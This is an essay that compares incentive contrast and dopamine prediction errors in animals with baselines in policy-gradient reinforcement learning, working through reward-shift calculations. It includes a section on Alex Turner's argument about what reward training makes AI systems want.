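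Resemblance between formulas is also weaker evidence of a shared learning rule than it may appear. Dawson (2008) compared the Rescorla-Wagner model with the perceptron, a simple neural network that also learns from its errors. The two are formally equivalent, but they predict different outcomes in some conditioning experiments because they differ in the details of how they compute updates.

Animals do not always learn as the Rescorla-Wagner model predicts. In one type of experiment, a light first signals two rewards, one some time after the other. The experimenter then adds a tone and leaves out one of the rewards. Since the animal now gets less than it expects, the tone should become a signal that reward will be missing. It does when the two rewards come close together, but when they are further apart, the animal learns to expect reward after the tone. This is a serious problem for the model,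 and it arises with the same sort of event that produces contrast, a reward smaller than the animal had learned to expect.

### Prediction errors in the brain

If animals use this rule, something in their brains should carry the prediction error. The best candidate is dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons in the midbrain release into the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions. In recordings from monkeys since the 1990s, these neurons fire in a burst after an unexpected reward, respond little to a reward that a cue has fully predicted, and fire below their normal rate when a predicted reward does not come. Brain scans in humans show a similar pattern in the striatum.

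The actor-critic model fits the anatomy of this region well. In a proposal that Mikhael and Bogacz describe, one set of striatal neurons stores the critic's prediction and inhibits the dopamine neurons. If the dopamine neurons also receive a signal about the reward, their firing reflects reward minus prediction. The dopamine they release then adjusts both the neurons that store the prediction and a second set, which influences movement and would be the actor.

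However, a prediction error in the brain does not show that animals learn a policy directly. They might use the error to estimate what each option is worth and choose the one with the highest estimate, without a policy gradient. Li and Daw (2011), in *Signals in human striatum are appropriate for policy update rather than value prediction*, designed an experiment to distinguish the two possibilities. People in a brain scanner chose repeatedly between two options that sometimes paid money. After each choice they saw what they had won and what the other option would have paid. The two options' chances of paying out varied independently, so the experimenters could separate the effects of the obtained, forgone and expected rewards.

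Suppose a participant picks the left option and wins, and the right option would have won too. A learner that keeps a separate estimate for each option should raise both estimates, because both options did well. The size of each increase depends on the prediction error, which rises with the option's reward and falls with the reward the learner expected from it. A learner that keeps only a relative preference should hardly change, because left did no better than right and the two rewards have opposite effects on the preference.

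Li and Daw found the second pattern. Activity in the striatum rose with the reward participants obtained and fell with the reward they missed, and it did not depend on the reward they expected. The participants' choices also depended on both rewards from the previous trial. Li and Daw concluded that the signal was suited to training habits or relative preferences between actions rather than updating a separate value for each action.

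This is good evidence for policy learning, but it supports only part of the shared-rule view. A Rescorla-Wagner error must fall as expectation rises, and Li and Daw found no effect of expectation. They found a signal that tracked reward obtained minus reward forgone, which is the advantage a leave-one-out baseline gives for a group of two answers. In this task, then, the human striatum resembled a group comparison more than a critic. The result may partly reflect the display. Unlike rats in a runway, people who can see what the other option paid have a ready-made standard of comparison, so they have less need of a learned one.

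Later scanning studies found a role for expectation. *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* (2017) also reports a striatal signal that rose with the difference between the chosen and unchosen outcomes. But this signal fell as people expected a larger advantage from their choice, so it behaved as a prediction error about relative value. *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain mediate learning* (2017) reports high-resolution scans of 39 adults, in which errors in predicting the value of the situation, the kind a critic produces, appeared in the striatum and in one of the midbrain areas that supply it with dopamine. It also reports signs of separate learning about the value of individual actions. The human brain may therefore combine an actor-critic system with separate learning of action values. If so, the shared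 rule would describe only some of what people learn.

### Does dopamine train policies directly?

Brain scans that measure blood oxygen give only indirect information about dopamine. In mice, researchers can record dopamine activity directly and switch it on with light. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (Coddington, Lindo and Dudman, 2023) used both techniques to test whether dopamine trains policies.

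In the experiment, thirsty mice heard a half-second tone and got a drop of sweetened water one second after it ended. The water came regardless of what the mice did, but over some 800 trials they learned to collect it faster, partly by starting to lick before it arrived. For nine mice, the researchers compared a model that learns to predict reward with a REINFORCE-type policy-gradient model with the same number of adjustable parameters. The policy-gradient model fitted the course of learning better.

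Mice with the largest dopamine responses to the water in the first 100 trials later licked the least before it arrived and were the slowest to collect it. If dopamine carried the error in this learning, these mice should have learned more than the others. Coddington and colleagues proposed that dopamine instead determines how much the mouse learns from each trial, while some other signal determines the direction. In the policy-gradient formula, dopamine would then correspond to the step size, not the difference between reward and baseline.

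They tested this by using light to roughly double the dopamine response to the water. Five mice received this boost only on trials in which they had licked in advance, and six others only on trials in which they had not. The first group ended up licking less in advance than the second, although it should have licked more if extra dopamine acted as extra reward.

The step-size hypothesis predicts this odd result. A mouse that licks in advance already collects the water about as fast as it can, so chance variation can only make it slower than expected, and its errors on those trials tend to be negative. A larger step size on those trials therefore makes the mouse learn mostly from worse-than-expected results. On trials without advance licking, the errors tend to be positive, so a larger step size encourages licking. Coddington and colleagues also simulated four other roles for dopamine, including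 a signed prediction error and reinforcement of whatever the mouse had just done, and each gave the wrong direction for at least one of the two groups.

Four new mice given the first group's treatment with much stronger stimulation licked more in advance, as they would if dopamine did carry an error. Many earlier experiments had used stimulation of about this strength, so some of the evidence that dopamine acts as a teaching signal may come from dopamine levels that a drop of water never produces.

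The study supports the shared-rule view's claim that animals adjust their policies directly, and the model that Coddington and colleagues favour still learns from the difference between actual and expected performance. But the study separates dopamine from the advantage, and the link between them had been the main reason for locating the shared rule in a particular part of the brain. Its groups were small, and the task involved no choice between alternatives. A later study of mice, *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* (2024), supports value learning instead. Models that learn a value for each action in each situation captured the main features of the dopamine signals, most closely in the part of the striatum that researchers associate with habits. Neuroscientists have not settled whether dopamine trains policies, values or both.

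### What the shared rule would mean for AI

Some AI researchers draw conclusions from the likeness without relying on any particular account of dopamine. In *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities*, Alex Turner, who works on AI safety, argues that a reward changes a system during training by strengthening the internal computations that led to it, and that what the system ends up wanting depends on which computations those were. He therefore rejects the idea, often used to describe reinforcement learning, that it produces systems that want reward.

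Turner gives the example of a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs and starts by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. The treat makes the dog more likely to do something that leads towards standing, but it does not represent the trainer's goal. Similarly, if a person rewards an AI system by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever the system used to recognise rubbish and carry it to the bin. A desire for the button itself would grow only if thoughts about the button had already helped produce the behaviour.

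With a baseline, training strengthens only the computations that precede a better-than-expected result. On Turner's account, this affects which habits of reasoning persist, but it gives the system no particular reason to care about being above average. Training would strengthen such a concern only if it were already among the computations that led to good answers.

Turner uses the comparison with humans to answer an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky argues that evolution selected humans solely for passing on their genes, yet humans do not make this their explicit goal, so we should expect training to produce AI systems that do not pursue the goal they were selected for. Turner replies that a single human life is a better model of AI training than evolution is. A person starts with built-in reward circuitry and develops values through many small changes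 to one brain, driven by rewards and by learning to predict what happens next. AI training also makes many small changes to one network by similar means. Billions of people have developed values from reward circuitry, each in slightly different circumstances, whereas evolution produced humans only once.

Turner concedes that brains differ from AI systems in structure and training, which weakens the evidence. But he argues that in almost every way that human learning differs from AI training, evolution differs from it more. That could be true even if both are poor analogies for AI training. One reader also replied that people get most of their values from society and language rather than from their reward circuitry. In 2025 Turner revised part of the argument, writing that he had overlooked the effect of training on text. Such training can give a language model thoughts about reward before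 reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen them after all.

Turner's argument requires only that animals and AI systems both change through small updates that depend on reward, and that what they come to want depends on the details of those updates. The updates don't have to follow the same formula. Turner expects the details to matter, and lists advantage actor-critic training, REINFORCE and reward prediction errors as mechanisms that might respond differently to the same change in feedback. If he is right, the most relevant animal evidence is what an animal still prefers long after a history of rewards, rather than a temporary drop in running or drinking.

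## The case that contrast is emotion, memory or search

The temporary drop after a cut in reward may reveal little about lasting preferences, but a pure prediction-error account does not explain it. Under the Rescorla-Wagner formula, expectation approaches a smaller reward from above, so an animal whose behaviour followed its expectation would never undershoot the level that suits the smaller reward. Suppose the reward falls from 10 to 1 and each trial closes 30% of the gap between what a rat expects and what it gets. Its expectation is 7.3 after one small reward, 5.41 after two, 4.09 after three and 1 + 9 × 0.7ⁿ after n. Faster learning would not produce an undershoot, because expectation never falls below the new reward at any learning rate up to 1.

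The error itself looks more like contrast, because it is largest at the start and then fades. Over the first four small rewards it is −9, −6.3, −4.4 and −3.1. Suppose that a rat's drinking depends on the value of the solution in its mouth plus one twentieth of the error. The shifted rat would then drink as if the solution were worth 0.55 on the first trial, 0.69 on the second and 0.78 on the third, while the control drinks as if it were worth 1. This produces both the undershoot and the recovery. However, the extra term is an assumption about how the error affects behaviour at that moment, not part of the learning rule. Psychologists have disagreed for decades about what corresponds to that term in a real animal.

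### Four explanations

Crespi called his two effects depression and elation, names that imply opposite emotions. On this view, a rat is dejected when it gets less reward than it expects and excited when it gets more, so cutting and raising the reward should have similar effects in opposite directions. Anything that dampens emotion in general should reduce both effects.

Abram Amsel's frustration theory, developed from the 1950s, holds that an animal that gets less than it expected reacts immediately with primary frustration, which energises whatever it does next. After several disappointments, the sights and smells on the way to the food start to evoke frustration in advance. The food still attracts the animal, but the anticipated frustration repels it, so it hesitates. This would explain why the slowing in a runway takes several trials to reach its peak. The theory has no comparable explanation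 for positive contrast.

Amsel and Roussel tested the energising effect in 1952 with two runways placed end to end. Rats ran faster in the second runway when they had found no food at the end of the first. Critics replied that food in the first runway might slow rats down, rather than its omission energising them. According to *Frustrative nonreward*, both effects occur. In a version with levers, as the gap between the two parts grew from 2 to 20 seconds, responding weakened after an omission and strengthened after food.

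John Capaldi explained contrast by memory rather than emotion. In his account, a rat waiting to run remembers its last reward, and that memory is part of the situation in which it learned to run. After a cut from ten pellets to one, the rat remembers one pellet, so the situation has changed and the old habit is harder to retrieve. If so, contrast should fade with repetition, because the rat will by then have earned food for running while remembering the small reward. The account has difficulty explaining positive contrast, since a rise in reward changes the situation too and should also weaken running.

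Charles Flaherty proposed that contrast in drinking has stages. After tasting the weaker solution, the rat first leaves the spout to search for the better one, and it drinks less because it is searching. When the search fails, an emotional stage begins, in which the rat is in conflict over whether to drink the weaker solution. Drugs that reduce anxiety should therefore have little effect during the search and more during the emotional stage.

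Search and emotion may also serve the same purpose. Mauricio Papini and others argue that frustration evolved to break an animal's attachment to a place that no longer provides food. Mammals have large brains and high energy needs, so a mammal that kept returning to an empty site would soon run short of energy.

### Drugs and stress

Flaherty and Howard Becker found the timing that the two-stage account predicts. Benzodiazepines, a class of anti-anxiety drugs, reduced contrast when rats received them before the second day of the weak solution but not before the first. Alcohol had the same pattern. If the drugs had only increased the rats' appetite for sugar, they should have worked on both days. They did work on the first day in rats that had been through earlier cuts or had a longer first session with the weak solution, so their effect seems to depend on experience of the loss. Barbiturates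 are harder to explain because they reduced contrast on either day, which should not happen if the first day is only a search.

Search also does not fully explain the first drop in drinking, because rats lick less after a cut in reward even when they are restrained and cannot go anywhere.

After some treatments, rats behave as the Rescorla-Wagner formula predicts. In a runway, rats given the benzodiazepine chlordiazepoxide slowed gradually to the speed appropriate to the small reward, without dropping below it. Rats with damage to the insular cortex, a region whose functions include taste, showed the same pattern in a drinking experiment. These results are the best evidence that two processes normally operate together, one that adjusts behaviour to the new reward and another that temporarily pushes it lower.

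Some of the evidence for emotion does not depend on how much the animal drinks or how fast it runs: after a cut in sucrose, rats' stress hormones rise and the rats become less sensitive to pain. In experiments described in *Frustrative nonreward*, physical restraint before a cut made the drop in drinking larger but did not affect rats whose sucrose stayed the same. Rats also drink more alcohol after sessions in which their sucrose has fallen from 32% to 4%, and afterwards they show less anxiety in a standard test. This looks like self-medication, but the rats that recover fastest from a cut also work hardest for alcohol, which is odd if they drink to relieve distress. The review therefore also considers the possibility that frustration makes animals seek stimulation.

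Drug results from other procedures are less consistent. Phelps, Mitchell and colleagues (2015), in *Psychopharmacological characterisation of the successive negative contrast effect in rats*, trained rats to poke their noses into a lit hole for four food pellets. Once a week the reward fell to one pellet, and in those sessions the rats responded and collected the food more slowly. Diazepam, another benzodiazepine, reduced the slowing of responses in one group of twelve rats but had no reliable effect in the other. These rats had experienced many reward cuts, so the drug should have had a good chance of working. A drug that provokes anxiety also did not increase the effect of the cut.

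In these drug tests, Phelps and colleagues compared each rat's one-pellet sessions with its own four-pellet sessions, so part of the slowing may have been an ordinary response to less food. An earlier experiment with the same task included rats that only ever earned one pellet, and the shifted rats were slower than these rats.

Crespi's symmetry between elation and depression also looks doubtful. In *Negative mood affects the expression of negative but not positive emotions*, Clarkson, Leach and colleagues (2020) put some mice in a bad mood by picking them up by the tail twice a day for nine days. They moved others in a plastic tunnel, which mice mind much less. The tail-handled mice later reacted more strongly than the others when sucrose fell from 32% to 4%, but no differently when it rose from 4% to 32%. If elation and depression were two ends of one scale, a low mood should have affected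 both reactions.

The result deserves some caution, partly because mice are difficult to test this way. These mice drank more of the 4% solution than of the 32%, so Clarkson and colleagues relied on the number of licks in each burst rather than intake. With only eight mice for each combination of handling and sucrose, they could also easily have missed a modest effect on rises.

### Dopamine after a cut

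If dopamine carries a prediction error, it should fall when a rat finds 4% sucrose where it expected 32%. In *Attenuated dopamine efflux in the rat nucleus accumbens during successive negative contrast* (2004), Genn, Ahn and Phillips measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, while rats drank. Control rats that had always had 4% sucrose showed a clear rise in dopamine, which was still present ten minutes after they stopped drinking. Rats switched from 32% to 4% showed no significant rise and started fewer bouts of licking.

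Dopamine therefore followed the relative value of the sucrose, as the shared-rule view requires, but it did not behave like a simple prediction error. The control rats expected the sucrose they got, so their error should have been about zero, yet their dopamine rose. The shifted rats had a large negative error, which should have lowered their dopamine, but it only failed to rise. The sampling method collects fluid over minutes, too slowly to detect the brief bursts and pauses that researchers usually identify with prediction errors. Genn and colleagues took the dopamine level to reflect how attractive the sucrose was at that moment, which affects how often a rat starts to drink.

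The shifted rats may also have had less dopamine because they were drinking less. Phelps and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence that dopamine is a cause as well. Amphetamine, which raises dopamine, reduced the effect of the cut, and a drug that blocks dopamine receptors increased it. Both findings are consistent with dopamine affecting how vigorously an animal acts, whether or not it also affects learning.

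### New surroundings and second cuts

In the Rescorla-Wagner model, an animal's expectation of reward depends on the cues present, so an animal that meets a small reward in an unfamiliar place, after an unfamiliar signal, has little basis for expecting more. Wiegmann and Smith (2009) tested this with eighty bees in *Incentive Relativity and the Specificity of Reward Expectations in Honey Bees*. In the first session, an odour presented under either blue or green light signalled a drop of 40% sucrose solution for half the bees and 10% for the rest. Ten minutes later, a different odour under the other light signalled 10% sucrose for all the bees.

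The bees used to 40% sucrose learned the second odour poorly. In a final test, 16 of these 40 bees extended their tongues to it, compared with 32 of the 40 bees that had only had weak sucrose. Of the bees used to 40% sucrose, 34 responded to the first odour, so they had not lost their appetite. In a second experiment, some bees received their first drops of sucrose in the dark with no odour, and the contrast was just as strong. According to Wiegmann and Smith, rats also show contrast after a radical change of surroundings.

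A reference level that isn't tied to any cue could explain the bees' behaviour. Reinforcement comparison has one, because all its actions share a single running average of past rewards. With a step size of 0.1, an average that starts at zero reaches 16.4 after five rewards of 40, but only 4.1 after five rewards of 10. A further reward of 10 then counts as −6.4 for a learner used to 40 and +5.9 for one used to 10, whatever the odour. The result is therefore hard to explain with a critic that has learned about particular situations, but not with prediction errors in general. This explanation does not apply easily to rats, though, because their expectation of strong sucrose recovers too quickly for a slow average.

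Surroundings do affect contrast in some experiments with rats. In *Contexts Control Negative Contrast and Restrict the Expression of Flavor Preference Conditioning*, rats had 32% sucrose in one place and 4% in another, and then 4% in both. They then drank similar amounts in both places, but during the first two minutes they licked in shorter bursts where they had had the stronger solution. The rats apparently compared the weak solution with what they used to get in that place, as well as with what they remembered from elsewhere.

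Repeated cuts in reward are a better test of Capaldi's account. He and Lynch found no contrast on a second cut in food pellets, as he would expect, but contrast in drinking was undiminished after nine cuts. Flaherty and colleagues also cite an experiment in which contrast did not appear until the third reduction in the percentage of runs that ended in food, the reverse of what Capaldi's theory predicts. Changed memories may still contribute to the first drop in running speed, but they cannot explain why contrast persists in drinking.

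Flaherty and his co-authors suggested that the cause of contrast may change with repetition. This fits well with the later finding that anti-anxiety drugs reduce contrast on the first day in rats that have been through earlier cuts. A rat that has already searched for the strong solution and failed to find it may skip the search and go straight to the emotional stage.

### Drinking less without running more slowly

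If a single error trained both predictions and actions, as in an actor-critic system, it should affect both the work an animal does for a reward and how it consumes the reward. Sastre, Lin and Reilly (2005), in *Failure to Obtain Instrumental Successive Negative Contrast*, looked for both effects in the same rats. In their first experiment, five lever presses gave a rat 30 seconds at a drinking spout. When saccharin replaced the strong sucrose in the spout, the rats' licking fell by more than 1,000 licks in the first session and stayed below the controls' for four sessions, but their rate of lever pressing fell only to the controls' level.

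In two further experiments the rats worked by licking an empty spout, and again only their licking of the sucrose or saccharin fell below the controls' level, so the kind of movement does not explain the difference. In a fourth, they ran down a runway for sucrose, and the switch to a weaker solution reduced their drinking but did not slow their running below the controls' speed. Sugar itself does not prevent contrast in running. Burns, Dupree and Lorig had found in 1978 that rats ran more slowly than controls when eight sucrose pellets became two, but not when a 30% sucrose solution became 3%.

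Sastre and colleagues suspected that other behaviour had interfered or that the conditions were not ideal, and did not conclude that work for liquid rewards is immune to contrast. In the third experiment they began counting licks on the empty spout while the sucrose was already available, when they could no longer earn anything. A rat that returned to the empty spout to look for better sucrose would look like a rat working hard. Another laboratory had found contrast in lever pressing for sucrose, in sessions with 30 or 40 very short drinks, although Sastre and colleagues could not reproduce it with drinks of two to five seconds.

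Even so, these rats' drinking shows that they noticed when each press or run began to earn a worse reward. Their pressing and running adjusted to the new reward much as the Rescorla-Wagner formula predicts, but their drinking did not.

### Persistence after intermittent reward

Animals rewarded only some of the time usually persist longer when the rewards stop than animals rewarded every time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect. For example, when experimenters remove a submerged platform that rats have learned to find in a pool, rats that found it on only some trials keep searching that part of the pool longer than rats that found it on every trial.

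Simple prediction-error models predict that animals rewarded only half the time will stop responding sooner once rewards end than animals rewarded every time, which is the opposite of what happens. Suppose that a reward is worth 10, each trial closes 30% of the gap between the expected and actual reward, and an animal stops responding when its expectation falls below 2. An animal rewarded every time starts from an expectation of 10 and needs five trials without reward to get below 2. An animal rewarded half the time starts from about 5 and needs only three. The models also predict that animals will persist longer after larger rewards, but rats in a runway usually give up sooner.

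According to frustration theory, whether a rat keeps running after the food stops depends on what it learned to do while frustrated. A rat on intermittent reward becomes frustrated when it finds nothing, and soon starts to feel frustrated in advance. It keeps running and sometimes finds food, so anticipated frustration becomes a cue for running. When the food stops altogether, the frustration is familiar and the rat carries on. A rat that always found food has never learned to run in that state, so frustration makes it hesitate or look elsewhere.

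Capaldi's account is similar, but uses memory in place of emotion. On some training days the rat finds food just after an empty run, so the memory of an empty run becomes a cue for running. Persistence therefore depends on the order of the trials. If the empty runs always came last in the day and the rat had forgotten them by the next morning, they should add little persistence. In Amsel's account, persistence depends more on whether the empty runs were frustrating.

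*Frustrative nonreward* reports one finding that favours an emotional component. Rats with a history of intermittent reward do not drink extra alcohol after a cut in reward, whereas other rats do. Intermittent reward therefore seems to reduce the distress as well as teach the animal to act in spite of it.

A more complex learner could persist without frustration if it tracked how likely each run of failures was. When half of all trials are rewarded, five failures in a row happen by chance about 3% of the time. When every trial has been rewarded, a single failure is a sign that conditions have changed. Such a learner still uses expectations, but it must also judge whether the old conditions still hold, which it cannot do from a single running estimate of reward.

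### The reply from the shared-rule side

People who favour a shared rule can accept most of this evidence. An animal can be frustrated only if it gets less than it expected, so something must first compute the difference. *Frustrative nonreward* identifies the habenula as a likely site for this computation. This small structure deep in the brain becomes active when an expected reward fails to arrive, and it suppresses the dopamine neurons. On this view, emotion is one effect of a negative prediction error.

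*A System Computational Model of Implicit Emotional Learning* (Puviani and Rama, 2016) presents a mathematical model along these lines. In the model, the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, compares the expected outcome with the actual one. The difference changes the emotional response that the animal will expect next time, and the amygdala then produces a response of that size. Disabling part of the amygdala in rats largely abolishes contrast in drinking, so the amygdala is a plausible source of the emotional response.

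The emotion can also affect later learning. In one set of experiments, rats received an injection of the stress hormone corticosterone immediately after their first session with the weak solution. The injection slowed their recovery over the following days when the solution had been cut from 32% to 4%, but not when it had been cut from 8% to 4%. The hormone came too late to change how much they drank in that session, so it presumably strengthened their memory of the disappointment. The lack of effect after the smaller cut also indicates that an error has to be fairly large to leave an emotional memory. *The Silver Lining in Disappointment* (Nautilus, 2025) reports that researchers at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology found that disappointment triggered brain changes in mice that predicted whether the animals would adapt their behaviour.

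But error signals and emotion can move in opposite directions. *Frustrative nonreward* describes an experiment in which people sometimes lost money unexpectedly. Those whose brains produced more of a rhythm that researchers associate with negative prediction errors were quicker on the next trial, while a weaker rhythm went with more reported frustration. If frustration were only the feeling of the error signal, a stronger rhythm should have gone with more frustration.

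When rats learn that a 32% solution will follow a 4% one in every session, they drink less of the 4% solution than rats that get 4% twice. The comparison resembles the one rats make after a cut in reward, but anti-anxiety drugs do not affect it, and neither does disabling the part of the amygdala that matters for successive contrast. Animals can evidently act on a comparison without frustration, so a drop in responding is not enough to identify the process that caused it.

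### Credit or immediate performance

Contrast is evidence that animals assign credit as a policy gradient does only if it changes what an animal does next time, before it meets the small reward again. Much of the drop in drinking does not meet that standard. A rat in a runway experiment stops licking and starts to move about a few seconds after it tastes the weaker solution. Learning could be that fast if every lick counted as a trial, but a direct reaction to the taste is enough to explain the rat's behavior.

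Slower running for fewer pellets is better evidence, because the rat slows down before it reaches the food and must be drawing on earlier trials. But it may have learned to anticipate frustration instead of losing a tendency to run. The experiments with sucrose solutions support this caution, because the rats reacted strongly to the weaker solution but did not run or press less than the controls. They should have done so if a result below expectation simply took credit away from the action before it.

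The evidence most relevant to credit comes from a choice between levers. Rats learned that one lever signalled twelve pellets and the other signalled two, and they preferred the first. *Frustrative nonreward* reports that when the experimenters cut the twelve pellets to two, the rats switched to the lever that had always signalled two. If they had tracked only expected reward, they would have preferred the first lever until the two expectations met, and then been indifferent. When the experimenters disabled part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, the rats kept choosing the first lever, although the same treatment left contrast in drinking intact. The drop in drinking and the change in preference therefore depend on at least partly different processes. Only the change in preference resembles what a policy gradient does to an action whose reward has fallen below the baseline.

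## The case that a baseline only reduces noise, tested on a reward shift

When rats abandon a lever whose reward has fallen, a result below expectation seems to have taken credit away from the action before it. A single policy-gradient update does something similar, because a reward below the baseline makes the action just taken less probable. Averaged over the actions the learner might take, however, the baseline has no effect on the update, so high and low expectations produce the same change. If the baseline only reduces noise, modern policy gradients should not show successive contrast. A cut in reward is a good test of this, because a baseline that takes time to adjust is then far from the reward.

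### Why the baseline cancels

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, proved the result for the methods he named REINFORCE. The baseline b can be any number, provided that it does not depend on the action the learner has just taken. Apart from the step size, subtracting b from the reward adds −b ∇ ln π(a) to the update. To find the average of b ∇ ln π(a), weight each action by its probability:

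Σ π(a) b ∇ ln π(a) = b Σ ∇π(a) = b ∇ Σ π(a) = b ∇1 = 0

The first step replaces the gradient of ln π(a) with the gradient of π(a) divided by π(a), so the probabilities cancel. It also moves b outside the sum, which is valid only if b is the same for every action. The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

A baseline of 1,000 therefore gives the same average update as a baseline of zero, but individual updates are much noisier. Williams pointed out that his theorem gives no reason to prefer one baseline to another. He recommended reinforcement comparison because learners in simulations often reached good policies much faster with it.

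### Relative credit without a baseline

Suppose the policy uses the softmax rule, which makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its preference. If the learner takes action c, the policy-gradient update changes the preference for c by α(r − b)(1 − π(c)). If the learner takes any other action, the update changes the preference for c by −α(r − b)π(c).

Let q(c) be the average reward for c and v the average reward under the current policy. Weighting both cases by their probabilities gives an expected change of

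α [π(c)(q(c) − b) − π(c)(v − b)] = α π(c) (q(c) − v)

The baseline drops out of the average update, leaving the action's advantage. Even when training subtracts nothing from the reward, an action is reinforced on average only if it does better than the policy's average.

For example, suppose a learner runs on 90% of trials, earning a reward of 1, and pauses on the other 10%, earning nothing. Without a baseline, a pause doesn't change the learner's preferences, because its reward is zero. But each run lowers the preference for pausing by 0.1 times the step size, so that preference falls by an average of 0.09 times the step size per trial. Pausing becomes less likely even though it is never penalized. Credit is relative because the probabilities of the actions must sum to 1.

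If relative credit teaches a system to judge outcomes by comparison, removing the baseline should therefore not prevent it.

### A cut from 10 to 1

The same runway can be used to test a reward shift. The shifted learner has trained with a reward of 10 for running and nothing for pausing. It runs with probability 0.9, so its expectation is 9. The reward for running then falls to 1. A control learner has only ever had the reward of 1. Suppose it also runs with probability 0.9, so its expectation is 0.9. Real controls might run less often, but if both learners have the same policy, any later difference between them must come from their expectations.

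In the 1998 form of reinforcement comparison, only the preference for the action taken changes, by the step size times the difference between the reward and the reference reward. The shifted learner runs on 90% of trials and gets 8 less than the reference reward, so its preference for running falls by an average of 7.2 step sizes per trial. It pauses on the other 10% and gets 9 less, so its preference for pausing falls by an average of 0.9, and the gap between the two preferences shrinks by 6.3. For the control, the preference for running rises by 0.09 and the preference for pausing falls by 0.09, so the gap grows by 0.18.

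This is negative contrast. The two learners started with the same policy and now get the same reward, but only one starts to run less.

The undershoot also fades. Suppose both step sizes are 0.1 and every trial changes the learner by the average amount for that trial. The shifted learner's probability of running falls from 90% to about 58% after ten trials. By then the reference reward has fallen far enough that running is reinforced again, and the probability returns to 90% after roughly 70 more trials. The learner undershoots and recovers without any emotion, search or separate memory of the better reward.

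Under the softmax gradient, the gap between the preferences grows by 0.18 step sizes for both learners. The average hides very different individual updates. This table gives the change in the gap, in step sizes, for four baselines when running earns 1:

| Baseline | After a run | After a pause | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (shifted learner) | −1.6 | +16.2 | +0.18 |
| 0.9 (control) | +0.02 | +1.62 | +0.18 |
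| 0 | +0.2 | 0 | +0.18 |
| 0.1 | +0.18 | +0.18 | +0.18 |

Both actions earn less than the baseline of 9. Nine updates in ten follow a run and make running less likely. The rest follow a pause, which earns even less, and make running more likely. Each of these is about ten times as large as an update after a run, so the average update still makes running slightly more likely.

The table also shows that a baseline does not always reduce noise. The outdated baseline of 9 makes the updates far more variable than no baseline, while a baseline of 0.1 eliminates the variation.

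### Why a short run can look like contrast

An experimenter who watched a few softmax learners for a few trials could easily report contrast. Suppose the step size is 0.1 and the baseline closes a tenth of the gap to the latest reward on each trial. A shifted learner that runs on all of the first five trials ends with a 79% chance of running, while a control that does the same stays at about 90%. Nearly half of shifted learners run on all five. If a shifted learner happens to pause on the first trial, its chance of running rises to 98%.

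Most learners therefore undershoot, while a minority overshoots. Rats show no obvious counterpart to that minority. If their contrast arose in this way, some rats should run more readily than before immediately after a pause, and in a large group their effect should roughly cancel out that of the others. But experimenters report contrast as a difference between group averages, which an effect that averages out cannot explain.

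Williams had noticed that baselines can change how a learner behaves as well as how fast it learns. With two actions and fixed rewards, any baseline between the two rewards makes every update favour the better action. The control's baseline of 0.9 does this because it lies between the rewards of 0 and 1. If both rewards are positive and the baseline is zero, each action becomes more likely whenever the learner takes it, so the learner may settle permanently on the worse one.

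*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) separated this effect from noise. Its learners chose between three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, using the natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the action taken. The paper compared baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below the one with the least variance, which make the updates equally noisy. All 15 learners reached the best action with the high baseline, but some settled on the second-best with the low one.

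Chung and colleagues call the low baseline committal because most results exceed it and strengthen whatever the learner just did. They call the high baseline non-committal because most results fall short of it and push the learner towards other actions. After a cut in reward, an outdated baseline is too high, so the learner drifts away from its habit. After a rise, it is too low, and the learner becomes more fixed in its current behaviour. Both effects are in the same direction as incentive contrast, although the average update stays the same.

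*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that, for the same variant, the variance of the updates is unbounded with or without a baseline. Yet a baseline equal to the policy's expected reward, combined with a suitable step size, ensures that the learner reaches the best policy. The paper attributes this to less aggressive updates, which prevent the learner from committing to a poor action before it has tried the others enough. A baseline can therefore affect training in ways other than reducing noise, even when it doesn't change the average update.

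### What the factor (1 − action probability) does

Reinforcement comparison produces contrast because it lowers the preference for a common action more often than for a rare one. In the example, it lowers the preference for running nine times as often as the preference for pausing, so a reference reward that is too high mostly reduces running's preference.

This imbalance disappears if each change is multiplied by one minus the probability of the action taken, a correction Sutton and Barto mention in their exercise. Each run then counts for a tenth of its former amount and each pause for nine tenths. Since running happens nine times as often, the two actions have equal total weight.

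With this factor, the shifted learner's preference for running falls on average by 0.72 step sizes and its preference for pausing by 0.81. The gap between them grows by 0.09, the same as for the control, so multiplying by the factor removes the contrast.

The cancellation is exact only with two actions. If the learner splits its remaining 10% of choices equally between grooming and sniffing, both unrewarded, the gap between the preferences for running and grooming shrinks on average by 0.29 step sizes for the shifted learner and grows by 0.05 for the control. Some contrast returns because the factor no longer balances the weights. The full softmax update, which also changes the preferences for the actions not chosen, restores the balance for any number of actions.

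Two rules that both subtract an expected reward can make opposite predictions about a reward shift. Incentive contrast in rats fits the older rule much better than the newer one, and engineers train language models with methods derived from the newer rule.

### A rise from 1 to 10

To test a rise in reward, the learners swap histories. The shifted learner has an expectation of 0.9 when running starts to earn 10, while the control, which has always earned 10, has an expectation of 9. Under reinforcement comparison, the gap between the preferences grows by 8.28 step sizes for the shifted learner and by 1.8 for the control. This is positive contrast and, measured in preferences, it is exactly as large as the negative contrast after the cut.

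The effect on behaviour is smaller. With a step size of 0.1, the shifted learner runs about 7 percentage points less often than the control after one average trial following the cut. After the rise, it runs only about 4 points more often, because a learner that already runs 90% of the time has little room to improve. A symmetrical rule can therefore produce asymmetrical behaviour, much as ceiling effects do in rats.

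Under the softmax gradient, both learners' gaps grow by 1.8 on average. Running adds 1.82 to the shifted learner's gap but only 0.2 to the control's, so a short series of trials can again look like contrast.

### Baselines and the two kinds of contrast

These calculations assume a baseline that lags behind the reward. A group-relative baseline never lags, because the training procedure calculates a new one for each group of answers.

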